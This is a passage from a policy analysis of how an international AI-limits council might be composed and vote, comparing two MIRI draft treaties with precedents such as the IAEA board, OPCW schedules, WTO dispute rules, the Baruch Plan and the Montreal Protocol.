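| **United Kingdom** | Likely | Depends on Google DeepMind | Doubtful |
| **United Arab Emirates** | Likely, if location counts | Possible | No seat |
| **Russia** | Doubtful | Doubtful | No seat |

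Russia could still get a seat as the most advanced state in eastern Europe, and Brazil and South Africa would probably represent their regions in the same way. A seat held on this basis is much weaker than the permanent seats that the fifteen-member draft offers Russia, Britain and France.

Combining the measures would seem fairer, but it brings back the problem that defeated the IAEA's experts. Take an imaginary host state with 3% of the world's computing capacity and no chip industry, and a manufacturing state with 1% of the capacity and 5% of chip production. If computing capacity has weight $w$ and chip production has weight $1-w$, the host ranks higher when

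$$3w > w + 5(1-w)$$

which means when $w$ is more than about 0.71. No technical fact determines whether the weight should be 0.6 or 0.8, so the two states would be arguing over a seat while appearing to argue over a formula.

Both MIRI drafts require states to declare their large chip clusters, so the technical body would have inspected figures for computing capacity, an advantage over the IAEA of the 1980s. If those figures determined seats, states would have a reason to declare chips they might otherwise hide, and also a reason to buy more. Using each state's holdings on the date of signature would remove the incentive to buy more, but the list of council members would slowly go out of date, as the Security Council's list of permanent members has.

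### Taiwan

Taiwan ranks first on the measure an agreement would most need to take into account, because controlling the supply of AI chips means controlling what leaves Taiwanese factories. But China regards Taiwan as part of its territory and would almost certainly not sign a treaty that listed Taiwan as a party. The government in Taipei once sat on the IAEA's board. It was elected as "China" in 1963 and lost its standing in the agency after the UN recognised Beijing in 1971.

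Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Scher and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly declared itself bound by the treaty's principles. IAEA inspectors still work there under a three-way agreement between Taiwan, the United States and the IAEA. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, in which Taiwan would declare that it follows the AI agreement and would open its sites to routine inspections, challenge inspections or both.

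The arrangement is a good precedent for inspection, since it has worked without anyone having to settle Taiwan's status, but a poor one for representation. Unlike Taiwan's reactors, which supplied electricity to Taiwan, its chip factories supply the world, and the two-member draft would have the technical body approve each transfer of AI chips. Because either council member can veto the technical body's decisions, China would gain a formal say over Taiwan's most valuable industry, while Taiwan would have none. Taiwan would have to rely on the United States to defend its interests in a council where the United States would also be bargaining with China over other issues.

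The draft's clause on inviting other states to debates covers only parties to the agreement, and Taiwan would not be one. Drafters could widen the clause, and there are precedents for including Taiwan in bodies to which China belongs. Taiwan has been a member of the World Trade Organization since 2002 as a "separate customs territory", and it takes part in the decisions of the main fisheries commission for the western Pacific as a "fishing entity". A comparable label for a chip-producing territory might let Taiwanese officials attend the council's discussions of chip production, though getting them a vote seems unrealistic.

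### Two states governing the rest

The best argument for starting with only the United States and China is that they could break the agreement soonest. If Scher and colleagues are right about the gaps between countries, an American pause alone would gain around six months, while a joint pause with China would gain a couple of years. The two governments could use that time to bring in everyone else. Waiting for a large conference to agree on a seat formula could take just as long, since the IAEA's members spent 22 years negotiating the 1999 enlargement.

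A small council is also easier to run. In 1987, when IAEA members were considering a board of 44, the United States warned in a circulated paper that a larger board would find it harder to reach consensus, cost more, and drift from executive work into legislation. Mayhew reports that Italy, Belgium, Portugal, Spain and Sweden replied that a larger board would be more transparent and would give dissatisfied regions more responsibility. Both sides had a stake in the outcome, since the United States already had a safe seat and the five European states were backing a plan with seven designated seats for western Europe.

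These arguments make a stronger case for a small council than for one with exactly two members. The United States and China could not control the chip supply without the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. A council of five or six that included the main suppliers could still meet at short notice, and its members would have more reason to enforce export rules they helped write. However, if the council kept its consensus rule, each added member could block decisions.

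A more basic objection is that two governments would rule all the others, which would have no vote on later changes. Scher and colleagues mention economic sanctions as a way to bring in reluctant states, so joining might not be entirely voluntary either. Even if a council can legally bind states that have no seat on it, which is a separate question, its decisions can look illegitimate to the governments that have to carry them out.

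UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a version of this objection in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and that every nation needed a seat at the table (KBC 2026). He was speaking at the conference where China announced its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which President Xi Jinping presented there as an answer to the call of the Global South. China might therefore find it awkward to join the United States in a council that excluded those countries.

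India made this complaint in 1956, as the IAEA was being founded, warning that a board dominated by a few industrial countries would create "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it. Later events only partly support the objection. The board's share of the membership shrank from 23 of 60 states in the agency's first year to 35 of about 180 in 2025, but states kept joining. However, they had reasons to join that an AI agreement might not offer. The IAEA helps its members use nuclear technology, and each member has a vote in a general conference that elects most of the board. The two-member draft has no such conference.

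It offers invited states a right to debate instead, and the IAEA once tried something similar. In 1961 its general conference voted to create more board seats for Africa, the Middle East and Latin America, but then failed to elect an African state to the existing board. Britain proposed that two African states take part with every right except a vote. Some governors called this "second-class membership", according to Mayhew, but nobody voted against it. Ghana and Tunisia accepted in 1962. The enlargement took effect the following February, and by that autumn Congo and Morocco had full elected seats.

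Observer status was tolerable in that case partly because a full seat would follow. The two-member draft includes no such guarantee, and the two founders would choose which states to invite. Setting a date for the first election in the founding text would address much of the objection while still letting the United States and China run the council in its first years.

### Enlarging a council later

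Drafters take a considerable risk if the founding text leaves enlargement to later negotiation, but the IAEA made one such change quickly. When China joined in 1984, the board recommended, without discussion, adding another "most advanced" seat, and the general conference agreed the same year. China sat on the board from then on, although the amendment did not formally take effect until 1990.

The African, Middle Eastern and South Asian members had been asking for more elected seats since 1977. In 1999 the conference approved a board of 43, with five more designated members and three more elected ones. The amendment needs acceptance by two-thirds of the agency's members, and by July 2025 it had 68 of the 120 acceptances required, Mayhew reports. The number required has risen as the agency has grown, from 96 in 2007 to 120 in 2025, or about 1.3 a year. Acceptances rose by only eight between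 2017 and 2025, or one a year, so at these rates the amendment will never take effect.

Besides enough acceptances, the change requires the board and the conference each to approve, by a 90% majority, a list that assigns every member to one of the eight regions. The regional groups choose their own members, and no government controls who belongs. Arab states refused to admit Israel to the Middle East and South Asia group before a comprehensive peace in the region. When Mayhew asked governments about a draft list, some replied that even the existence of one would be too sensitive, and others told him that there were several.

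States without a region cannot stand for an elected seat. Kazakhstan had no region for more than thirty years. Just before the 2025 conference, it announced that it would run against the Philippines for the Far East's seat anyway, and the Far East group then agreed to admit it. Twelve members still had no region in 2026.

The fifteen-member draft could easily recreate this problem, because it provides for regional balance without saying which region each state belongs to. Negotiators should settle each state's region before signature, while a state that dislikes its placement still has leverage and the others still want it to join.

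Drafters could also schedule reviews. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a majority of the OPCW's council ask the conference to review the council's composition, once members have carried out the rules on destroying weapons and production plants. In November 2026, the Asian group was seeking more seats, according to TASS's *Russia calls on OPCW member states to support its candidacy* (2026). But a review only opens the discussion. A stronger clause would make the council's membership lapse after, say, six years unless the parties renewed it. States with seats would then also lose something if talks failed.

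### When an important state loses its seat

Elections can also unseat a state that the designers expected to stay on the council. In November 2023 Russia, Ukraine, Poland and Lithuania competed for three eastern European seats on the OPCW's council. Russia came last with 65 votes, one short of the 66 it needed. This left it off the council for the first time in the organisation's history, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Fails To Win Seat on Chemical Watchdog Board* (2023).

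Russia again failed to win a seat on the OPCW Executive Council in 2024. In 2025 the eastern European group could not agree on a list of candidates, so the whole conference voted. Slovenia, Slovakia and Ukraine beat Russia and Armenia, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Germany at the 30th Conference of States Parties to the OPCW*. On 24 November 2026 Russia received 46 votes, against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* (2026), from the Russian state news agency TASS.

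Russia's representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, complained that the voters were changing the formula laid down in the convention. He said that more than a third of the seats would now belong to states with shared military commitments (TASS, *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc*, 2026). His complaint about the formula has some basis, because one of the five eastern European seats should "as a rule" go to the state with the region's most significant chemical industry, which is probably Russia. But this is an understanding that does not guarantee Russia a seat, and most governments evidently thought that Russia's conduct outweighed the size of its industry.

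The OPCW can function without Russia on its council. Russia remains a party, with a vote in the conference and a duty to admit inspectors. An AI council would have much more difficulty functioning without the United States or China, because either could train a dangerous system by itself and would have little reason to obey limits set by others. Both countries probably need guaranteed seats, which neither the OPCW's "as a rule" wording nor ICAO's elections would give them.

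The same reasoning does not apply to all five permanent members of the Security Council. The fifteen-member draft would let Russia, Britain and France keep their seats without election, whatever they did and however far they fell behind in AI. Drafters could instead attach conditions to a guaranteed seat. The Chemical Weapons Convention suspends the vote of a member that falls two full years behind on its payments, unless the conference accepts that the delay was beyond the member's control. An AI agreement could similarly suspend the vote of a council member that refuses inspectors.

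## Setting the voting rule and the veto

A guaranteed seat is worth little to a state if the other members can outvote it. Its value depends on the voting rule, which sets how many members it takes to block a decision and what happens when a member is absent or stays silent.

### Approval and objection

An approval rule requires a yes from every member, while an objection rule lets an act stand unless a member says no. If every member attends and states a view, the two rules give the same result, because one unwilling member can block the act under either. They differ when a member stays silent, which blocks the act under an approval rule but not under an objection rule.

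The two-member draft uses both approval requirements and vetoes. The larger permitted training runs need approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector, so either government can stop a run by not sending its inspector. But many of the technical body's decisions stand unless the United States or China vetoes them, so a government has to object to block one, and the other government will know that it did.

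The choice between an approval rule and an objection rule can make a large difference. Suppose two governments respond independently, and each approves an act 60% of the time, objects 20% of the time and otherwise fails to respond. An approval rule, which requires both to approve, lets through $0.6^2$, or 36% of acts. An objection rule, which requires only that neither objects, lets through $0.8^2$, or 64%.

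An objection rule needs a deadline, but the draft's article on the council does not set one. Without it, the technical body could apply a decision for a year before a veto overturned it.

"Consensus" can refer to more than one voting rule. The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* defines it as the absence of a formal objection from any member present at the meeting. Under this objection rule, absent states cannot block a decision. The two-member draft requires "consensus among members" for all "proactive" decisions, but it defines neither term and sets no quorum. The requirement most naturally means that both governments must agree, but under the WTO's definition, either could make these decisions alone whenever the other was absent. Adding a sentence that requires the express agreement of both would prevent this.

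The UN Security Council shows how practice can turn an approval rule into one where a member must object to block a decision. The UN Charter requires the "concurring votes of the permanent members" for decisions of substance, which appears to set an approval rule. In practice, the Council lets a resolution pass when a permanent member abstains or is absent. In 1950, while the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council over who should hold China's seat, the Council called on UN members to help defend South Korea.

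### Majorities, and majorities with conditions

In a council of fifteen, a simple majority of all members is eight votes, so blocking a proposal takes eight members. A two-thirds majority is ten votes, so blocking takes six.

These figures change if the rule counts only members "present and voting". *Article XVII* of the convention on trade in endangered species defines these as the parties that cast a vote for or against, so abstentions don't count. KEI's *Voting rights in treaties* (2024) reports that the European Union's negotiators threatened to walk out of the 2024 talks on a pandemic agreement if only parties present could vote. The EU wanted to cast its member states' votes whether or not they attended.

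A double majority requires a proposal to pass two tests. The International Wheat Agreement of 1949 (copy at the National Library of New Zealand) gave exporting and importing countries equal total votes on its executive committee, and no exporter could hold more than 40% of the exporters' share. Also requiring a majority within each group prevents either from imposing terms on the other. An AI council could require one majority among the states with most of the computing power and another among the rest. The 40% cap would be hard to transfer, because a group needs at least three members for none to exceed 40%, and the United States and China together hold most of the world's AI computing power.

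Another kind of double condition requires a majority that includes particular states. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water allows an amendment only with a majority of all parties, including all of the original ones (UK Parliament, 1963). The original parties were the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, so each has a veto. Similarly, a Security Council decision of substance needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, while a procedural decision needs any nine votes.

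Under the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, an amendment needs votes in favour from more than half of the parties and none against. Any party can therefore block an amendment by voting against it, but a party that abstains or stays away does not hold it up, according to an analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists. This would be a good way for an AI council to keep vetoes without letting a boycott stop its work, although the council would need more than two members.

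### Reverse consensus

Under reverse consensus, a decision stands unless every member agrees to reject it. The WTO adopted this rule for disputes because ordinary consensus had failed. Under its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a ruling needed consensus, so the losing state could block it (Palmeter and Mavroidis, 2012, *Adoption and Implementation of Reports*). According to *Arrested Norm Development*, a paper on the WTO's disputes system, the European Economic Community admitted in 1988 that this arrangement might seem "illogical".

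Since 1995 the WTO has adopted a panel's ruling within 60 days unless a party appeals or all the members present, including the winner, agree to reject it. The same default applies to setting up a panel. In November 2026 Brazil requested a panel on additional US duties. The United States can delay that panel until the next meeting but cannot prevent it.

The WTO kept ordinary consensus for appointing appeal judges, however, and the United States has used this rule to block new appointments, leaving the appeal body unable to hear cases since 2019. The United States says the body exceeded its mandate. On 25 September 2026, it blocked the selection of judges for the 100th time, according to *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* (McLoone 2026).

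A state that loses a WTO dispute can now appeal to a body with no judges, so the ruling never takes effect. Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) counted 25 such appeals. Kanth's *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (2026) reports that at a single meeting in February, the United States appealed a ruling against its tax credits and blocked a request from 130 countries to appoint judges.

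The system has not collapsed. Members had brought 55 new cases by October 2026 despite the paralysis, and the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, insists that the system still works (The Jakarta Post, *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform*, 2026). Some members, including China, Brazil and the EU, have used a substitute appeals arrangement since 2020. But one state recovered much of the veto that the 1995 rules took away. Drafters who remove a veto over rulings should check whether a state can still block the appointments and budgets that rulings depend on.

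### Consensus favours whatever happens by default

A member with a veto can block change, so its power depends on what happens if the council does nothing. From 1998, WTO members repeatedly agreed not to charge customs duties on digital products such as software and films. The promise was temporary and lapsed on 30 March 2026, when members could not reach consensus on extending it. By May, 60 of the WTO's 166 members had agreed to ban these duties permanently among themselves, Mail & Guardian reports.

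In March 2024 Russia similarly vetoed the Security Council's renewal of the expert panel that tracked violations of sanctions on North Korea. Thirteen of the fifteen members had voted to keep the panel, which closed at the end of April.

The two-member draft's temporary measures have the same weakness. A government that dislikes an emergency cut to a training threshold can wait thirty days for it to lapse.

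Under a consensus rule, a member that wants weaker limits only has to block cuts to them, because better algorithms make a fixed limit less restrictive. Scher and colleagues argue that consensus makes their agreement resilient to short-term pressure to relax the limits, but this is true only of the numbers in the text.

### How the fifteen-member draft counts votes

The fifteen-member draft gives its five permanent members no veto. Under Article III, each member has one vote. Appointing or recalling the director-general requires a two-thirds vote, and all other decisions require a majority. On matters of substance, the council first seeks consensus. If there is none after 24 hours, a majority of members present and voting decides. The 1996 test-ban treaty sets a similar 24-hour pause for its conference but then requires a two-thirds vote.

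The ten elected members could therefore outvote all five permanent ones. The permanent members also could not stop a meeting by walking out, because the quorum is two-thirds of the council and the other ten would meet it. Any six members could break the quorum by staying away together, which would keep the council from deciding anything.

If only ten members attend, six votes are a majority of those present. If four of the ten abstain and the rule counts only votes cast, a measure can pass by four votes to two, with barely a quarter of the full council in favour. That seems too few to settle a dispute over something like a training threshold.

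Article X of *If Anyone Builds It* requires "a majority of the Executive Council" for challenge inspections. This could mean a majority of those present, such as six votes at a meeting of ten, or eight of all fifteen members regardless of attendance. A state facing an inspection would insist on eight. The drafters could avoid that argument by writing the number into the text.

### Working out the odds

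A simple model gives a sense of how much the rule matters. Assume that each member agrees to a proposal with probability 0.6, independently of the others, and that all members attend. Two-member consensus then succeeds with probability $0.6^2$, or 36%. For a majority of fifteen, the probability is

$$\sum_{k=8}^{15} \binom{15}{k}\, 0.6^{k}\, 0.4^{15-k} \approx 0.79$$

The table applies the same assumptions to the other rules for a council of fifteen.

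| Rule | Votes needed | Who can block | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Consensus** | 15 | Any member | Under 0.1% |
| **Majority, with vetoes for five members** | 8, including all five | Any of the five, or any eight members | 8% |
| **Majority, with vetoes for the United States and China** | 8, including both | Either of the two, or any eight members | 32% |
| **Two-thirds** | 10 | Any six members | 40% |
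| **Simple majority** | 8 | Any eight members | 79% |
| **Reverse consensus** | 1 | Only all fifteen together | Almost 100% |

Most of the difficulty in passing proposals comes from vetoes, and council size matters much less. A council of fifteen in which only the United States and China have vetoes passes almost as many proposals as a council of those two alone. Scher and colleagues argue that fewer parties make for a faster agreement, but this is more a reason to limit the number of vetoes than the number of seats.

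The unclear inspection clause could make proposals much less likely to pass. In the same model, with ten members attending, a proposal passes 63% of the time if it needs six votes and 17% of the time if it needs eight.

However, governments do not vote independently. Allies vote together, and small states often follow a larger one that supplies their aid or security. If the fifteen members form three blocs of five, and each bloc votes as a unit with the same 0.6 probability of voting in favor, the chance of a majority falls from 79% to 65%, because it now requires two blocs. The chance of consensus, which requires all three, rises from under 0.1% to about 22%. Bloc voting therefore narrows the gap between the two rules.

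With two members, the chance of consensus depends heavily on how closely their interests align. Consensus succeeds 60% of the time if the United States and China always want the same thing, but only 20% of the time if they disagree as often as the 0.6 figure allows. The two might agree on almost anything after a frightening accident. China's probability of agreeing to an inspection of a secret Chinese data centre is probably close to zero, whatever its average across all proposals.

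Proposals are also fixed in the model, but diplomats rewrite them to win votes. More proposals would therefore pass under consensus than the table shows, but some would be much weaker than their sponsors wanted.

### The Baruch Plan

The best-known attempt to remove a great-power veto came in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic plants and license and inspect the rest. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the system was working.

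In his speech of 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch called punishment the heart of the matter. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a state only if all five permanent members agreed, so each could veto its own punishment. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," Baruch said. He proposed removing the veto only for atomic violations.

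His reason was that there would be too little time for a long debate. A state that illegally seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret.

Within days the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. The two governments disagreed about timing. The American plan let the United States keep its bombs until inspections were running, while the Soviet plan would have removed them first.

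Gromyko rejected the American plan at a closed meeting on 24 July. *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (nuremberg.media, 2021), a partisan account from the Soviet side, lists majority voting among the Soviet objections and argues that the majority belonged to the United States. The commission's vote supports that point. On 30 December it adopted its report, including the ban on vetoes, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported that Gromyko again objected to losing the veto and said that the plan violated the Charter.

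The control plan went further than Baruch's speech by denying every government a veto over inspections as well as punishment. Its wording is in another document at the National Library of New Zealand.

But the commission could only make recommendations, and the report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto the proposal to remove its veto. The Council never approved the plan. The commission stopped work in 1949, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb that August.

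The veto was probably not the main obstacle. The Soviet Union was already building a bomb and did not want foreign managers in its atomic industry. According to the introduction to *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a University of Maryland collection of Soviet documents, Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. Dean Acheson, who had chaired the committee that wrote the plan's first version, thought that Baruch's punishment clauses added nothing to a treaty and would almost certainly lead the Soviet Union to reject it.

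### Whether a great power will join without a veto

Defenders of the veto point out that no state has to sign. They argue that a government will stay out if it expects other states to outvote it on a matter of national survival, and that an AI agreement needs both the United States and China. The founders of the UN accepted the veto in 1945 because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would have joined without one. Scher and colleagues similarly write that American and Chinese strategic interests "must be accommodated". The fifteen-member draft does much less to accommodate them, because it would let eight other states order an inspection of an American or Chinese data centre.

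Baruch's objection to the veto applies even more strongly to AI. A veto is most useful to a state that has something to hide, and the states best able to build a superintelligence would hold the veto. Under the two-member draft, the council can find a violation only by consensus, so the accused government would have to vote against itself. The UN Charter partly solves this problem. A state that is party to a dispute must abstain from votes on settling it peacefully, but it can still vote on sanctions or force.

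Great powers have sometimes joined international bodies without a veto. The United States and Russia both had large stocks of chemical weapons when they joined the OPCW, whose council decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, but both were ready to give those weapons up. The United States also accepted reverse consensus in trade disputes, then disabled the appeals process when it came to dislike the rulings. These cases suggest that powerful states will accept being outvoted when they can tolerate losing. In September 2026 President Trump was unwilling to slow American AI development at all, so he was very unlikely to let a majority of other states decide the matter.

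A compromise is to keep the veto for new obligations and remove it when the council enforces existing ones. The United States and China could then each block a lower training threshold, but neither could block a finding that it had broken the current one. This is close to what Baruch proposed. A great power would give up less than under simple majority rule, since it has already consented to the limit that others would enforce.

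The compromise would not work in a council of two, because if the accused member cannot vote, its accuser decides the case alone. Neither government would accept that. With four or five members, the others could decide by majority without the accused member's vote. This is another reason to give a few chip-producing states seats from the start.

A council of two could instead use reverse consensus for some decisions. A request for information or an inspection would go ahead unless both members rejected it, so each could insist on checking the other, and refusing a check would visibly breach the agreement. In the simple model, such requests would pass 84% of the time instead of 36%. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used a similar reversed default for UN sanctions, so that no permanent member could veto their return.

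The two-member draft also limits the value of the veto by allowing any party with credible evidence that another state is developing superintelligence to take "protective actions", from cyber sabotage to military strikes, without the council's approval. The council reviews these actions afterwards, but a council member that carried them out would presumably keep its veto over the finding. If China blocked a ruling that it had cheated, the United States could still bomb the data centre and then veto a ruling that the strike was unjustified.

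## Letting the council change the rules

Voting rules matter most when the council votes on the limits themselves. A council might want to change three kinds of text. Technical values are figures and definitions, such as the $10^{24}$ FLOP ceiling on training runs. Annexes contain detailed procedures, such as how inspectors monitor a run. The main text contains the obligations, the council's powers and the voting rules. Most treaties make the main text hardest to change and provide a faster procedure for the rest.

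MIRI's drafts assign these powers differently.

| | Fifteen-member draft | Two-member draft |
|---|---|---|
| **Technical values** | Technical Secretariat, with a majority vote of the council | Technical body, subject to a veto by either council member |
| **Emergency changes** | Director-general; they lapse after 30 days unless a council majority approves | Director-general; they lapse after 30 days unless both council members approve |
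| **Annexes** | Conference of the Parties, on the council's recommendation | No organ named |
| **Main text** | All parties, with no votes against | Both council members |

In the fifteen-member draft, changes get harder at each level. Article XIV of *If Anyone Builds It* lets any party propose an amendment, but a third of the parties must support considering it, and a single vote against defeats it. If the council recommends the amendment, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. Under either procedure, even a small state can block an amendment that all the others support.

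In the two-member draft, the United States and China can rewrite the main text as easily as they can change a number. The council must send any proposed amendment to all parties and explain the reasons for it and its expected effects, but the other parties get no vote and no set time to comment. They can recommend amendments, which the council may ignore. Scher and colleagues write in their notes that amendments need "substantial support from the parties", but their article requires the support of only two. The council could use the same procedure to add a member, shorten the notice period for withdrawal or lift the ban on superintelligence. Whether such a change would bind states that never agreed to it is a separate legal question.

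### What happens if the council stays silent

Articles III and XIV of the two-member draft differ on whether changes to technical definitions and inspection protocols need the members' approval. Under Article III, the technical body "proposes" changes, which implies that the members must approve them. Under Article XIV, it "may change" the definitions and protocols subject to veto, which implies that changes stand unless vetoed. If the body put forward a lower training threshold and neither the United States nor China replied, the change would fail under the first reading and stand under the second.

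Other parts of the draft support both readings. The director-general's emergency power, which expires after thirty days, makes sense only if ordinary changes need approval. The technical body would not need that power if it could already change thresholds by itself. But Scher and colleagues also praise the structure for letting the technical body decide rapidly, subject to a possible veto, which suggests that changes take effect without approval.

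The emergency power also has gaps. The draft does not exempt emergency changes from the council members' vetoes during the first thirty days, so an emergency limit might last only a few hours. The draft also does not stop the director-general from reissuing the same order on day 31, so a temporary limit could become permanent if neither government vetoed it.

The two-member draft probably also contains a mistake. Articles III and XIV both list the articles whose details the technical body can change, but neither list includes Article VIII, on restricted research, even though Article VIII refers to Article III for the procedure. So the draft clearly allows the boundaries of forbidden research to be changed in an emergency, but it is less clear whether they can be changed at other times. The fifteen-member draft's lists include Article VIII.

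Both drafts list Article X, on challenge inspections, among the articles whose details can be changed. The 1996 test-ban treaty has a simplified procedure for technical changes, but changing its provisions for on-site inspections requires a formal amendment, according to an analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists. This more cautious approach seems wiser, since governments care a great deal about who may enter their sites and with how much notice.

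The technical body would at least have good evidence for its changes. Under Article XIII of the two-member draft, it can require tests of any model trained in a declared run to learn whether the thresholds need revising. It should therefore be among the first to know if models trained with $10^{23}$ FLOP start to match older ones trained with $10^{24}$.

The council must also invite all parties to a review conference every three years. The conference can discuss the agreement but cannot change it. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), calls for a review at least once a year. Scher and colleagues accept that their three-year interval may need to be shorter.

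### How shipping, aviation and health rules change

Amendments to shipping treaties once took effect only after a fixed share of the parties, usually two-thirds, formally accepted them. As more states joined, an amendment often needed more acceptances than the original treaty had needed to enter into force, according to the IMO, the UN's shipping agency. The resulting delays led IMO members to adopt tacit acceptance, under which an amendment takes effect unless enough states object by a deadline.

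The 1974 convention on safety at sea, known as SOLAS, uses this method for most of its technical rules. The IMO circulates a proposal at least six months before its safety committee considers it, and the committee adopts it by a two-thirds vote. Governments then normally have two years to object, but the committee can shorten this to one. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage, according to the text published by i-law, a legal database. Otherwise it takes effect six months after the deadline. The UK government's *Amendments SOLAS 1974* (2026) records that the committee set a deadline of 1 January 2024 for one set of changes adopted in November 2022. Amendments to the convention's main articles still need express acceptance.

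An AI agreement could copy the tonnage test by counting computing power instead of tonnage. Based on 2025 figures from Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, the United States could then block any change alone, while China could not.

Civil aviation comes closer to what MIRI wants, because a council makes the rules. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, two-thirds of ICAO's council, or 24 of its 36 members, can adopt a technical standard for all 193 member states. The standard takes effect after three months, or later if the council so decides, unless a majority of member states disapprove. A state that cannot comply must tell ICAO how its practice differs. ICAO usually spends a couple of years preparing a standard before the council votes on it.

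Amendments to WHO's International Health Regulations, which oblige states to report dangerous outbreaks, apply to every state that does not reject them within ten months of being notified. The World Health Assembly adopted a large set of amendments in June 2024, including one that created a new alert level called a "pandemic emergency". The United States, which had already announced that it was leaving WHO, rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, just before the deadline, saying they threatened American sovereignty. The amendments took effect for most other states that September.

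The American rejection did not stop the other states, but it left the United States outside the new rules. States that object to a SOLAS amendment can also stay outside it. *Treaty amendment procedures*, a survey of environmental agreements, discusses the risk that flexible procedures will split a treaty's members into groups with different obligations. Some division is tolerable in shipping, because a port can turn away an unsafe ship. It would not be tolerable in an AI agreement, at least for the main limits, because a state that opted out of a lower ceiling could go on training systems the others had given up.

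### The Montreal Protocol's adjustments

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a fast procedure, with no opt-out, for "adjusting" the limits on any chemical it already covers. The parties base these adjustments on regular expert assessments. Under the *Montreal Protocol*, the secretariat must circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting that decides on it. The parties try for consensus and can vote only as a last resort, by a two-thirds majority. According to the notes to *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, the decision binds all parties, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice.

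At first, the two-thirds majority also had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, which gave the largest consumers a strong position. An amendment published by the UN Environment Programme replaced this test with separate majorities among developing countries and among all other parties. In practice, the parties have always reached consensus.

The official notices take time to go out, so the actual delay is closer to eight months than six. Adjustments that the parties adopted on 29 June 1990 entered into force on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). Those adopted on 7 December 1995 entered into force on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments*.

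UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* shows that the parties adjusted the limits again in 1992 and 1997, and they have done so several times since. The original protocol required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main chemicals by the end of the century. The 1990 adjustments required a complete phase-out by 2000, and the 1992 adjustments moved the deadline up to 1996.

This is the best precedent for a body that keeps lowering a numerical limit. But manufacturers were developing substitutes for the banned chemicals, so each cut cost less than governments had feared. A company that wants to train a larger model has no comparable substitute.

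The procedure is also limited to chemicals already in the protocol. Adding a new one takes an ordinary amendment that states must ratify. An AI council with the same power could lower the FLOP ceiling every year, but it could not deal quickly with a new way of building AI that needed few chips.

### How Novichok agents got onto the chemical schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention has three schedules of chemicals that states must declare, and Schedule 1 is the strictest. States can change a schedule without ratification. The procedure, part of which is in *CWC Treaty Article 15*, works as follows.

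1. A party sends a proposal to the OPCW's director-general, who has 60 days to evaluate it.
2. The executive council recommends adoption or rejection within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
3. The recommendation becomes final unless a party objects within another 90 days.
4. If a party objects, the next conference of the parties decides.
5. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the director-general notifies the parties.

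Nobody had completed this procedure when a nerve agent poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, on 4 March 2018. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The agent was a Novichok, one of a group of Soviet-developed agents that were not listed in the schedules. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020) report in *Updating the CWC* that Western governments had known about these agents since the 1990s but had kept them out of the negotiations to protect their sources and avoid publicising a new class of weapon.

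Several governments called for action in April 2018, but only a party can start the procedure, and none did for six months. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted a joint proposal on 16 October, according to *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022). Costanzi and Koblentz give the date as 25 October, but the earlier date fits the timetable better, because the council recommended the proposal on 14 January 2019, exactly 90 days after 16 October. Russia dissociated itself from the council's decision but did not block it.

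Russia had meanwhile proposed its own list of five groups of chemicals. The council voted it down in February, largely because the OPCW's staff found that one group did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. On 9 April, a few days before the deadline, Russia objected to the joint proposal, and Burundi objected to the rejection of Russia's proposal. These objections sent both proposals to the conference. Russia dropped the disputed group in September, and the conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November.

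The changes took effect for all parties on 7 June 2020, according to OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019). However, the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021) gives 5 February 2021 as the date they entered into force for Canada.

The change took effect 600 days after it was proposed. Without the objections, it could have taken effect about eight months sooner. But Russia gained from the delay, since the final list includes chemicals from its own proposal, among them a class that the United States had researched during the Cold War. A right to object gives a state bargaining power even if it cannot win a vote.

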